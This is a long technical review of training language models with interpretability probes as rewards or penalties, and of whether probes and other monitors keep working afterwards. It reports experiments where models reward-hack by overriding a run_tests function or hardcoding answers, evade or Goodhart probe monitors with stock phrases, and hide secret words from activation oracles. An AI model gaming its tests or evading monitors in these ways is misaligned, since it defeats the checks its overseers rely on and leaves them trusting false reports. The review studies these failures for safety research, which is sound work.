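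Selection among responses is still at work, though. Take three programs the model might write, with invented scores and $\lambda=1$:

| Response | Test reward | Probe score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest program that sometimes fails | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Plain cheat | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Cheat with reassuring comments | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If the model only ever tries the first two programs, training favours the honest one. Once it tries the third, training favours that instead. A heavier penalty can help. With $\lambda=4$, the honest program earns 0.3 and the disguised cheat 0.2. But this works only because the probe still scores the disguised cheat higher than the honest program. If the comments brought the cheat's score below 0.1, no increase in the penalty would make the honest program earn more.

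The first term can also change activations as a side effect, since it changes the weights that produce them. If this representation drift happened to lower the score of the plain cheat, training would start to reinforce plain cheating. A developer can prevent this by running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the trained model's text. The score then depends only on the text, so the second term is exactly zero. Changes in the trained model's activations can't directly affect the reward, but text that fools the probe still gets a good score.

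### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

*Features as Rewards*, the largest experiment with a frozen copy, used probes to check long answers for invented facts. Checking with web searches is too slow and expensive to repeat for every response in a reinforcement learning run, and the probes cost about a ninetieth as much per graded correction. The paper is a preprint, and all seven authors work for Goodfire, which sells this approach and has faced public criticism for it.

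The team trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google with 12 billion parameters. The model first wrote about 77,000 long answers to factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, picked out some 5 million checkable claims from these answers, looked them up on the web, and found 23% unsupported. The team used these labels to train two probes on the original model's activations. One finds where each claim begins and ends, and the other estimates whether the claim is false. Both are small attention networks that combine activations from many tokens, so they are more complex than linear probes.

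When the second probe flags a claim, the model receives a new prompt that presents the text as a student's work. It has to keep, correct or retract the claim. In one example, the model had credited Babe Ruth with 12 World Series titles and corrected this to seven. When the original model tried to correct a false claim, it succeeded only 14.7% of the time.

Two more probes, trained on Gemini's grades, estimate whether a correction or a retraction has worked. They run on a frozen copy of the original model and supply the main part of the reward:

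- A correction earns its probe score, limited to the range from 0.1 to 0.95.
- A retraction earns at most 0.65, because retracting is easier. A correction that is too unspecific has the same limit.
- An illegible or badly formatted response earns −0.2. A response earns 0 if it is vague, mentions the exercise itself or does something other than what it announced. The original Gemma model judges all this from the text.
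- An adjustable penalty keeps retractions at about 40% of the total.

The team also penalised the model for moving away from a reference model, using the KL measure from the previous section with a weight of 0.02. The reference was at first the original Gemma, but after 192 of the 360 training steps they replaced it with the model in training. The model could then move further from its starting point, while the probes stayed fixed throughout.

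The main result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations on 999 held-out questions. Most of that reduction depends on running the probes while the model writes.

| Set-up | Reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Trained model alone | 10% |
| Original model, with probes and its own corrections inserted in the text | 31% |
| Trained model, with probes, but corrections kept out of the text | 31% |
| Trained model, with probes and corrections inserted | 57% |
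| The same, choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction | 58% |

Without the probes, the number of false claims fell from about 17.5 to 15.8 per answer, out of some 63 claims. The 58% also includes false claims that stay in the text but count as removed because the model corrects or retracts them straight afterwards. The largest contribution, 35 percentage points, comes from the effect of inserted corrections on what the model writes next. The original model made about a quarter fewer false claims once its own corrections appeared in its text, even though only a fifth of those corrections dealt with the error properly. Corrections in the text may make the model more cautious in general.

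The number of claims per answer hardly changed, so the training didn't simply teach the model to say less. In a blind comparison, Gemini chose the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time. Scores on most standard benchmarks stayed about the same, though MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

Training also made the model more likely to abandon true claims that the probe had wrongly flagged. The probe wrongly flags just over one true claim per answer. The original model stood by 37% of these claims, while the trained model stood by almost none. The developers' reward treated every flag as correct and gave no credit for keeping a claim, so the model learned to give way whenever the probe flagged something. It did this without evading any probe.

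### Did the probes survive?

After training, the team ran the two detection probes on the trained model's activations. With corrections kept out of the text, 88% of the claims the probes flagged were false, and the probes caught 61% of all false claims. The detailed results imply that they caught 62% before training, so this share barely fell. This is a mild test, because the probes only chose which claims the model had to reconsider, and their scores were not part of the reward.

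The optimization pressure fell mainly on the two reward probes, whose scores were part of the reward. The team used these probes to choose the best of 32 corrections, reading activations from either the frozen copy or the trained model. The success rates were nearly identical, so the probes ranked the responses much the same way with either model's activations. But this comparison can't detect a misleading correction that fools the probes equally well in both models.

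Using the probes to choose the best of 32 attempts helped the trained model less than the original. It raised the share of caught errors that the model properly corrected or retracted from 17% to 31% for the original model, but only from 52% to 55% for the trained one. Some of this shrinkage is expected, because training had already made high-scoring responses common. The score may also have become less informative about which of the remaining responses are good, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

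In its account of *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire concludes that changing behaviour was far easier than changing representations. The experiment isn't a fair test of that claim, because the reward probes ran on a frozen copy and the model would have gained nothing by changing its representations. The experiment does support the claim that the text improved over 360 steps of training with the probes as reward, according to a grader with web search. The team adds that longer training might change this. The same Gemini pipeline labelled the probes' training data and scored the final results, so a systematic error in its fact-checking would affect both, although the team did audit samples by hand.

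### Penalising a model for cheating on tests

Training can also use a probe as a penalty alongside an ordinary reward, as in the example with three programs. *Steering RL Training* (2025) compares several such penalties in a setting where the true rate of cheating is known. According to Manifund's *Mitigating reward hacking through RL training interventions*, Aria Wong ran the project with advice from Neel Nanda and Josh Engels, and it cost about $7,900 in computing and model fees.

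Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, was trained with reinforcement learning to solve programming problems. The environment checked each solution by calling a function that the prompt mentioned by name, `run_tests`. A solution could replace the real tests by defining its own function with the same name. The original model tried this in only 0.09% of responses. During training, it found the loophole after 80 to 100 steps, and by step 200 about 79% of its answers passed only the tests it had written.

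Wong used a monitor either to lower the reward of flagged responses (a penalty) or to leave them out of the update (screening). The monitor was a linear probe, another language model or the true answer, which she deliberately made less reliable in some runs. She did three training runs for each combination.

The probe-based penalty eliminated reward hacking in all three runs, although the probe was only about 80% accurate during training. A penalty based on the true answer, degraded to 90% accuracy, left reward hacking at an average of 15%. Wong suggests that the probe may detect something that comes before the cheating.

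A simpler explanation is that the difference could easily be chance. Most runs ended with either almost no hacking or a great deal, and the 15% average comes from one bad run out of three, so the comparison is between no failures and one. Another is that the probe may have missed few cheats. Accuracy is a poor measure of this because it treats false alarms and missed cheats alike. The model loses some learning from a false alarm, but a missed cheat earns the full reward. In the run that failed, a few cheats got past the degraded check at around step 50 and raised the average reward for cheating. The language-model monitor was right only about half the time, yet it caught 85–95% of the cheats and also gave some protection when used as a penalty.

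Screening was less reliable. One of the three runs with the probe ended in reward hacking, as did two of the three with the language model. A screened-out response has no effect on training, so screening does not train the model to avoid cheating. Even with a perfect monitor, the model increasingly wrote correct programs that also replaced the tests. These passed the screen because they were correct, and training on them sustained the habit of replacing tests.

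Models may also have learned to evade the monitors. In the runs that ended in hacking, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points over training, while in the others it fell slightly or rose. *Steering RL Training* treats this as only suggestive because there were so few runs.

The original benchmark appeared in a forum post, and two conference papers seem to continue the work. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* adds a medical chatbot that earns part of its reward for flattering the user. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* adds a third task, writing biographies, and its findings are less favourable to probes. Models could learn to evade even highly accurate monitors, whether probes or language models, by exploiting systematic flaws. Monitors that gave the model a more informative signal were better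 at suppressing hacking, but models evaded them more often. In the chatbot and biography tasks, better-designed monitors still reduced hacking from 70–100% to zero. The original result is therefore not limited to one task, but an accurate probe isn't enough to reproduce it.

### When the probe is the whole reward

The clearest failure comes from an unusually accurate probe. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) studied arithmetic puzzles that require a model to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. They first trained a half-billion-parameter model on the true results. A linear probe at the end of the model's reasoning could then tell right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Using the probe to choose among 16 attempts raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

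They then trained the model for another 100 steps with the probe's score as the only reward. Little changed for about 30 steps, but then the score climbed to 0.99 while accuracy fell from 57% to 32%. A second run, started from an earlier version of the model, went wrong almost immediately.

By the end of that second run, every response was full of phrases such as "step by step" and "verified". In the probe's training data, this style had often appeared with correct answers, so the probe had partly learned to detect the style. After the run, style and correctness were almost unrelated, but the probe still gave the responses the highest scores. Asked to make 62 from 97, 11 and 46, the model introduced its answer as a step-by-step analysis, then used 97 twice in an expression that equals 137.

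Selecting for text with high scores was enough to cause the collapse in Yeung and Ramaswamy's project. Their algorithm also treats the reward as a plain number and passes no gradient through the probe, so their explanation that the model had gradient access to the probe is misleading. The project therefore shows that omitting the second term of the derivation doesn't protect a model whose reward has an obvious flaw.

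They also report that the probe's direction gained some influence over the model's behaviour. Before training, adding it to the activations affected accuracy no more than adding a random direction. After training, adding it at one strength gave 25.3% accuracy, compared with 17.0% for a random direction. With about 100 puzzles per condition, the difference could be due to chance, and at a higher strength the random direction gave higher accuracy.

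This report was written for a Stanford course and was not peer reviewed. It tested one small model on one kind of puzzle, with one run from each starting point. The collapse was large enough that these limits cast little doubt on it, but it is unclear whether it would also happen in a larger model or on a less artificial task.

*When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a study of robots, is relevant to the same worry but is much weaker evidence. It used Octo-Base, a model that controls a simulated robot arm, and sparse autoencoder features associated with success. Without training the model, the researchers generated several possible movements and chose those with the best feature scores. The scores rose, but the robot succeeded in only one of four trials, compared with all four when it acted normally. Choosing movements at random also gave one success in four. So the features didn't help, but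 there is no sign that optimising them did more harm than interfering with the robot's normal choices, and four trials are too few to show much more.

### What separates success from failure

The experiments narrow the possible causes but don't isolate a single one, because they differ in too many ways and none varied the likely causes one at a time.

Making the desired behaviour easy to find seems to help. Gemma could withdraw any false claim by saying it wasn't sure, which earned a decent reward without any new knowledge. In the programming task, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* found that adding easier problems could reduce hacking, presumably because honest solutions then earned rewards more often. But the desired behaviour also has to score better than whatever else the model finds. The arithmetic model could already solve more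 than half of its puzzles before training with the probe, and it still collapsed. Reciting the right phrases raised its score on every puzzle, including the ones it couldn't solve.

The rest of the reward can make that more likely. When Yeung and Ramaswamy multiplied the probe's score by the result of an exact check, a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1 and the collapse didn't occur. But a developer with an exact check has less need for a probe. Goodfire's extra judges are a more realistic safeguard for tasks without an exact check, but they are weaker. They test whether a correction is readable and specific, so a fluent, specific falsehood passes.

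The effect of freezing the probe's copy of the model is harder to assess. Goodfire froze the copy, while Yeung and Ramaswamy reloaded it from the latest version of the trained model in every round. The reloading may not explain their result. They didn't test a frozen copy, which would have excluded drift as a cause but might well have rewarded the same stock phrases.

The remaining candidate is how closely training holds the model to its starting point. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, and the original model as the reference throughout, the policy that maximises the penalised reward is

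$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $r$ is the reward. In the programming example, the disguised cheat earned 0.8 and the honest program 0.6. Suppose that the original model was 100,000 times as likely to write the honest one. With $\beta=0.01$, the difference in reward multiplies the odds of the cheat by $e^{20}$, and it ends up thousands of times as likely as the honest program. With $\beta=0.05$ the factor is only $e^4$, about 55, and the honest program remains about 1,800 times as likely.

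The evidence broadly fits this. Goodfire's KL weight was 20 times that of the arithmetic project, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable because the algorithms and rewards differ and Goodfire changed its reference model partway through training. Taufeeque and colleagues found that raising the KL weight and the probe penalty made honest policies more likely. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* applied a KL penalty only to the model's predictions on the prompt, not to its responses. Without a monitor, this kept hacking below 3% on three tasks where it reached as much as 100% under ordinary training.

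By the same formula, a stronger KL penalty holds back every response the original model would rarely have written, including good ones. Goodfire's model had to learn to correct errors that it had usually failed to correct before, and too strong a penalty would have prevented it from learning this.

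## Do interpretability tools still work on a model trained with them?

If a probe stops flagging dishonesty after training, the model may have become honest, or the probe may no longer detect dishonesty in this model. To find out which, a researcher can test the probe used in training, a new probe for the same concept, and a different kind of tool. If the training probe fails but a new one works, the information is still in the activations, and the developer only needs labelled examples to recover it. If new probes also fail, a different kind of tool might still succeed.

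Researchers usually measure detection by AUC, the same measure as the AUROC in earlier sections. Suppose a probe gives two toxic answers scores of 6 and 3, and two harmless answers scores of 4 and 1. The toxic answer scores higher in three of the four pairs of a toxic and a harmless answer, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and anything lower means the probe tends to score harmless answers above toxic ones. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold for raising an alarm. If the threshold is 5 and training lowers every score by 2, the AUC is still 0.75, but the probe no longer raises an alarm for any of these answers.

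### Training against toxicity

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz tested both the probes they had used in fine-tuning and new ones. They asked Gemma-3-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model without safety training, to respond to toxic comments from online discussions. A separate text classifier classified 22–23% of its responses as toxic. They trained each linear probe on 500 examples to predict the classifier's label from the model's average activations at one layer.

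They used the probes in two ways. For preference training, the model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 prompts. They labeled the response with the lowest probe score as preferred and the one with the highest as rejected, then trained the model to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. In a comparison run, they used the text classifier to choose the responses instead.

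The other method put a frozen probe in the loss. Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned the model on toxic comments, as a developer might with unfiltered data from social media, and minimised

$$L_{\text{text}}+\lambda\,p_{\text{probe}}(h)$$

where $L_{\text{text}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting text, $p_{\text{probe}}(h)$ is the probe's estimate that the activations are toxic, and $\lambda$ was 1. Unlike in preference training, the gradient passed through the probe. A control run used the same data without the penalty.

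After training, they tested the probes they had used, two probes they had held out, and two new probes fitted to the trained model.

| Training | Toxic responses | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences chosen by text classifier | 11% | none | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preferences chosen by one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preferences chosen by ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
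| Toxic text, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 (not used in this run) | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Toxic text, one probe in the loss | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Toxic text, ten probes in the loss | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Preference training clearly reduced toxicity, and the probes still worked well afterwards. The penalty in the loss had a much smaller effect, preventing about three toxic responses across 100 prompts, which could easily be chance. The probes used in that training did slightly worse than in the control run, but new probes did at least as well as the control's. Wehner and Fritz think that training lowered the probes' scores but mostly preserved their order, and that resetting the threshold would therefore restore much of the accuracy.

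The lowest AUCs come from a model trained without any probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning from a probe's choices encourages the model to keep the distinction the probe detects. But they did only one run of each kind and describe the results as noisy. The new probes scored 0.770, although the held-out probes reached 0.866 on the same model. A new probe could have used the same direction as a held-out one, so the lower score probably reflects noise or too little data, not a loss of information.

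### Drift without a probe in training

*The Obfuscation Atlas* gives a stronger example of a tool failing after ordinary training. According to an independent review of the work, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a model to write Python functions and let it see the test that would grade them. Because of a length penalty, hardcoding the expected result earned more reward than solving the problem. No probe affected the reward. Before training, deception probes trained on other kinds of deception detected these hardcoded solutions with an AUC of about 0.99. Afterwards, their AUC was between 0.38 and 0.66. A new probe trained on examples from the task itself scored 1.00.

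In this example of representation drift, the information was still easy to read, but no longer along the general deception direction. Refitting the general probes to the trained model did not solve the problem, because the examples used to fit them still came from other tasks. The share of the model's responses that endorsed writing in the expected result rose from 10–40% to 45–65%, so the model may also have stopped treating the shortcut as dishonest. If so, the deception probes may have been reading the model's own view of its behaviour, and would therefore be poor detectors of behaviour the model considers acceptable.

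A calculation based on *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* gives an idea of how large the change was. Suppose that the activations for honest and dishonest answers form two equally spread, round clouds. If the direction that best separates them is at an angle $\theta$ to the old probe's direction, then

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{old}}=\Phi\big(\cos\theta\cdot\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}_{\text{new}})\big)$$

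where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a new probe scores 0.99, an old one at 30° still scores 0.98. At 60° it scores 0.88, at 80° it scores 0.66, and at 90° it does no better than guessing. On this simple model, the drop that Taufeeque and colleagues saw would need a change close to a right angle.

The same work found that smaller rotations do little harm in practice. It trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them to chat and reasoning models derived from those base models. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17° to 35°. Changes in the probes' AUC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027 on one set of prompts and from −0.015 to +0.053 on another. For the reasoning models, the probes kept more of their ability to separate the two classes than expected from the angle, and the size of the angle didn't predict which probes would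 get worse.

Other routine changes do more damage. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested frozen probes for four concepts on two models after twelve kinds of update. Storing the weights with less precision reduced the AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA adapters did so in 43% of cases, and in 54% when the adapter was trained on a model with reduced precision. Training new probes recovered most of the loss. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* reports that ordinary probes on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model also lost 0.08 to 0.10 of AUC after the model was fine-tuned to change its refusals.

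A probe can stop working as intended even when its AUC is stable. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds so that probes flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then measured the false-alarm rate after public model updates. The rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, with the largest increase from 1.01% to 15.12%, although no AUC changed by more than 0.0058. In one comparison the rate fell by at least half, making the probe more permissive than intended. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim report the result, resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts corrected the false-alarm rate without new labels.

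A probe can therefore fail even if the developer kept it out of training. To measure the effect of training against a probe, a researcher needs a control model that received the same training without the probe. Suppose a held-out probe's AUC falls from 0.95 to 0.85 after the model is trained against another probe. If it also falls to 0.85 in the control, training against the probe did no extra damage. If it stays at 0.95 in the control, the whole drop may be due to training against the probe. Comparing the trained model only with the original would not distinguish these cases. Taufeeque and colleagues made a comparison with this kind of control, and the review reports that adding a probe penalty to the reward did not increase the drift.

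### How long a direction lasts

Drift can also be slow enough for a direction to remain useful through most of a model's training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted persona vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from 17 published versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B, saved at different points in its training. Early versions can't follow instructions, so the researchers described a character with the trait and let the model continue the story.

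The researchers could extract the first usable vectors after 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors may exist even earlier, but the model can't yet write text coherent enough to reveal them. Adding the early vectors to the finished chat model's activations still made it show the traits, despite the rest of pretraining and three further stages of training on demonstrations, preferences and rewards. Vectors from later in pretraining generally had a stronger effect.

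The directions had changed a good deal in the meantime. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 (an angle of about 73°) with their counterparts at the end of pretraining, although unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would usually have a similarity close to zero. The content of the traits changed too. In the text used to extract the evil vectors, sadism became more common as pretraining went on.

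A vector can still be good for steering when it is no longer good for detection. Adding a vector whose similarity to the current direction is 0.3 still moves the activations partly along that direction, and a developer can compensate by adding more of it. Amplifying a probe's reading doesn't help, because it also amplifies everything else the probe picks up. By the earlier formula, a probe with that similarity would score about 0.76 where a new one scores 0.99, although real probes often do better than this. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested steering, so their results don't show how well an old persona vector would detect a trait.

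An exception appeared in a second model, Apertus-8B. Vectors for evil extracted before the model had trained on 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on its chat version, while the early vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy mostly kept working. How long a vector keeps working seems to depend on the concept and on how the developer trained the model.

Some evidence about detection over a similar period comes from probes that predict whether a model will answer benchmark questions correctly. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) reports that a probe fitted to an early version of OLMo-3 still had an AUC of about 0.75 on the final version, and that one fitted to an early version of Apertus had an AUC of 0.74 on its final version. Predicting correct answers is a different task from detecting deception, so this shows only that a probe can stay informative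 through a lot of training.

### Frozen or refitted probes

Refitting a probe during training seems sensible if representations drift, but researchers disagree about whether it would make the model harder to inspect afterwards. Nanda worries that repeated refitting would eventually produce a model that no probe of the same kind can read.

A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* disputes this. If the model has moved a concept to a new direction that a linear probe can still read, the commenter sees no reason to think the next move is more likely to make it unreadable. Refitting the probe would then only repeat the risk the developer took with the first one. Nanda replies that continued refitting puts much more pressure on the concept's readability. Both could be right, because the total risk can grow even if the risk from each refit stays the same.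 If each refit carried an independent 1% risk of making the concept unreadable, the risk over 50 refits would be about 40%.

The most direct test is in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, which used the penalty on probe scores from the first section. The researchers applied it to two models that readily answered harmful requests, a Mistral model and a Llama model whose refusals they had removed, and to a third model, Qwen3-14B, to try to make it more honest. They compared frozen probes with probes updated after every training step. In the harmfulness experiments, they also tried replacing the probe after each step with a new one fitted from scratch.

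Training against a detector has sometimes lowered the detector's reading without removing the behaviour, as happened here with the frozen probes. Training with updated probes did change the behaviour. On a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their beliefs, Qwen's honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, with no loss of general ability. The harmful models also improved, but they hardly ever refused. Asked how to make a bomb, the Llama model took "bomb" to mean a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other responses were broken text.

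New linear probes could still detect harmfulness after training, however the researchers had handled the probes used in training. At the best layer, linear probes had AUCs of 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models, 0.87 to 0.90 after training against a single linear probe, and 0.84 to 0.87 after training against a set of 16 nonlinear probes. For dishonesty, the best-layer AUC was 0.99 before training and 0.98 or 0.99 after. When the researchers fitted a new probe from scratch after every training step, harmfulness became harder to detect at some of the later layers, which is a small sign of the effect Nanda predicts.

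The training was short, though, with 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty, so it hardly tests what repeated refitting would eventually do. The main detection tests also used labelled answers written in advance. They show that the trained model still represents harmfulness when it processes harmful text, which is easier to establish than whether a probe can detect the model's own bad behaviour. In a harmless recipe written by the trained Llama model, one new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". New probes also scored only 0.69 to 0.72 on the honesty benchmark, where models lie under pressure. Training explains little of this weakness, because the original model's probe scored just 0.73. The probes were fitted to cases where a model was told to lie, and they never transferred well to lies told under pressure.

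Refitting the probe may matter less when its score is part of a reward. According to the same review of *The Obfuscation Atlas*, periodically retraining the probes made no substantial difference to how often models became honest. Another commenter on Nanda's essay suspects that reward-based training could do more general damage by teaching a model to avoid triggering many probes at once, while a gradient through one probe would mostly disable that probe. Nanda considers this an open question, and none of these experiments compares the two methods directly.

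### Whether different tools fail together

Nanda argues that a developer who loses one interpretability tool may still be able to rely on another: nonlinear probes might work where linear ones fail, models that read activations might work where all probes fail, and a probe for one concept might still work when a probe for another doesn't.

The last possibility has the most support, at least for ordinary updates. In Duan's tests, probes for private information lost at least 0.05 AUC in 57% of cases, and probes for harmfulness in 36%. Probes that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that sound alarming lost that much in only 8% of cases, even though some of the updates had trained the models on refusals. But the same probes often failed under different updates. Of the probes that failed under either of two kinds of adapter training, about three quarters failed under both. Some combinations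 of concept and layer seem fragile under many kinds of fine-tuning.

Having several probes for one concept may offer less protection than it appears to. Wehner and Fritz's ten toxicity probes had quite different directions, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.25, but they all read the same layer and were trained on the same classifier's labels. If that classifier misses a kind of toxicity, all ten may miss it. Wehner and Fritz found that using more probes gave little practical benefit when they could fit new ones instead.

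Changing the design of the probe may help more. Wehner and Fritz cite a 2025 study by Gupta and Jenner in which ordinary linear probes failed under reinforcement learning, but probes that combined tokens by attention, or took the highest score of any token, kept working. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* tested probes that compare each input's activations with those for a fixed set of reference inputs. On the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, these probes lost less than 5 points of AUC on average after fine-tuning, while ordinary probes lost 8 to 10. A change that disables one kind of probe may not disable the other, even though both read the same model's activations.

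Sparse autoencoders often still work after ordinary fine-tuning too. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* cites a test on Mistral-7B by Kissane and colleagues, who replaced one layer's activations in the chat model with an autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much of the model's ability to predict text remained. An autoencoder trained on the base model preserved 98.85%, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat model. On a small Gemma model, however, the base autoencoder reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly. Good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that the features keep their meaning. Galichin and colleagues, also cited there, found that features from the base model remained relevant in chat models but became active in different patterns.

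Activation oracles are a more flexible alternative. They are language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in words. *Activation Oracles* (2025), which trained and evaluated such models, warns that they are not fully reliable and that their confidence is poorly calibrated.

Fitting an oracle to a changed model can also create a new blind spot. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to use a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without revealing it. The researchers then trained oracles on these models' activations. An oracle trained on a model that was hiding "moon" often became worse at recovering "moon", even though the word was present throughout the oracle's training, but it could still recover other words from other models. Refitting a linear probe on labelled examples had usually restored detection,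 whereas training an oracle further on the model under inspection can make it worse at detecting the very concept the model is hiding.

Tests like this use models that researchers have deliberately given a secret or a bad habit. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that the method used to train such a model strongly affects how easily interpretability tools can uncover what it has learned, so two tools may appear to fail together on one test model and separately on another with the same habit. None of the experiments described here trained a model against a probe and then examined it with an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder, so it is still unknown whether those tools would detect what the probe no longer can.

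## Do these methods guarantee anything by construction?

If a developer freezes a language model's weights, trains a LoRA adapter on top of them, and later removes the adapter, the original weights are unchanged. The model therefore behaves as it did before on every prompt, and no testing is needed to establish this. This is a guarantee by construction, but it only preserves the original model's behavior, including any dishonesty.

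A property is guaranteed by construction only if it follows from the training procedure and a list of assumptions. It has to hold for every input the guarantee covers, including inputs nobody tested. It should also hold for the deployed model, where ablation and steering are no longer applied. Kaczér and colleagues found that steering cut misaligned answers by 96.6%. This is good evidence about the kinds of questions they asked, but it isn't a guarantee because it doesn't follow from the method.

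When Cloud and colleagues introduced gradient routing, they wrote that controlling a few safety-critical mechanisms, such as the capacity for deception, "might be sufficient to make significant safety guarantees". Some of these methods come with exact guarantees, but each guarantee is weaker than the property a developer wants.

### What projection blocks

With the projection from concept ablation fine-tuning, $h'=h-VV^{\top}h$, the chain rule gives the gradient that reaches $h$:

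$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}=(I-VV^{\top})\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h'}$$

The projection removes the part of the incoming gradient that lies along the unwanted directions. This holds for every training example, however much the concept those directions represent would help the model, as long as the projection stays on.

The statement covers only the point in the network where the projection acts. Suppose the early activations are $(x,y)$, where $x$ carries the unwanted concept, and the projection deletes $x$ a few layers later. If a layer in between adds $x^2$ to $y$, the deletion leaves $(0,\ y+x^2)$. Later layers still receive information about $x$, and the gradient flows back through $x^2$ to the weights that produced it. Projecting at every layer prevents this, but a layer can still write the concept along a direction that the projection doesn't delete.

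The algebra also can't show that $V$ contains the right directions, since somebody had to choose them by interpreting examples. The guarantee applies to the training run and not the finished model, because once the projection is turned off, any weights that already read a deleted direction affect the output again, like the weight of 0.3 in the job-applicant example.

### What linear erasure proves

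There is a stronger theorem about which edit prevents a linear probe from reading a concept. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear predictor can do better than a constant, meaning one that ignores the activations and always gives the same answer, if and only if the average activations are the same for every value of the concept. For a concept $Z$ that is either present or absent, the condition is

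$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=1]=\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=0]$$

where $X$ stands for the activations. The theorem covers all convex losses, including the usual loss for training a linear probe.

One half of the proof is short. If the loss is convex, the average loss over a class is at least as large as the loss at the class's average prediction. If the predictor is also linear, that average prediction is the prediction for the class's average activations. So the predictor can do no better than it would if every member of a class had that class's average activations. If all the classes share one average, it would then make the same prediction for every example, so it can do no better than a constant prediction.

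Many edits satisfy this condition, and the method called LEACE makes the smallest one. If $\delta$ is the difference between the two class averages, $\mu$ the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the activations, it replaces $x$ with

$$r(x)=x-\delta\,\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

Suppose the activations are $(y+1,\ y)$ for dishonest answers and $(y-1,\ y)$ for honest ones, where $y$ varies from answer to answer but averages zero in both classes. Setting the first component to zero would equalise the averages. LEACE instead produces $(y,y)$, which moves each answer's activations by exactly 1 and gives later layers something close to their usual input. In a test on short biographies, using LEACE to erase gender from a model's activations lowered the accuracy of predicting people's professions only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

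The theorem applies only to data that satisfy its condition. A developer estimates the averages from a sample, and they may differ in new data. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an optimally fitted linear probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the eraser's own fitting data. The probe would get that score however badly the eraser worked on other data, so the score is not evidence about new inputs.

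After erasure, a concept can also remain readable within groups. He et al. study hospitals that share the activations of image models instead of X-rays. A hospital might want the activations to reveal a collapsed lung but not whether the patient has had a chest tube. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung and 20% of the others do, and that some activation averages 1 for patients with a collapsed lung and 0 for those without. If the tube made no difference to the activation within either diagnosis group, patients with a tube would average 0.8 and the others 0.2. An eraser that equalises these overall averages therefore creates or leaves a difference within at least one diagnosis group, unless it also destroys the information about the diagnosis.

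After LEACE, a chest tube was still detectable in the real X-ray data among patients with the same diagnosis. The same could happen in a language model's later layers. If a layer can distinguish medical text from cooking text, it could detect a supposedly erased concept within each topic separately.

### Nonlinear readers and later layers

Linear erasure doesn't remove nonlinear information. The component in the earlier example, which is 0 when the model is polite and +1 or −1 equally often when it is insulting, already satisfies the theorem's condition.

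Two linear classifiers in sequence can recover a concept that a single one can't, if the first picks a class and the second uses that choice. For example, suppose a concept is present only when one component of the activations has a middle value. A linear classifier with three classes can sort that component into low, middle and high, and a second classifier only has to check for "middle". *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) proves more generally that the predictions of a multiclass classifier can reveal an erased concept, in some cases completely. Real networks apply nonlinear operations in every layer, so the next layer may be able to recover information that a linear probe can't.

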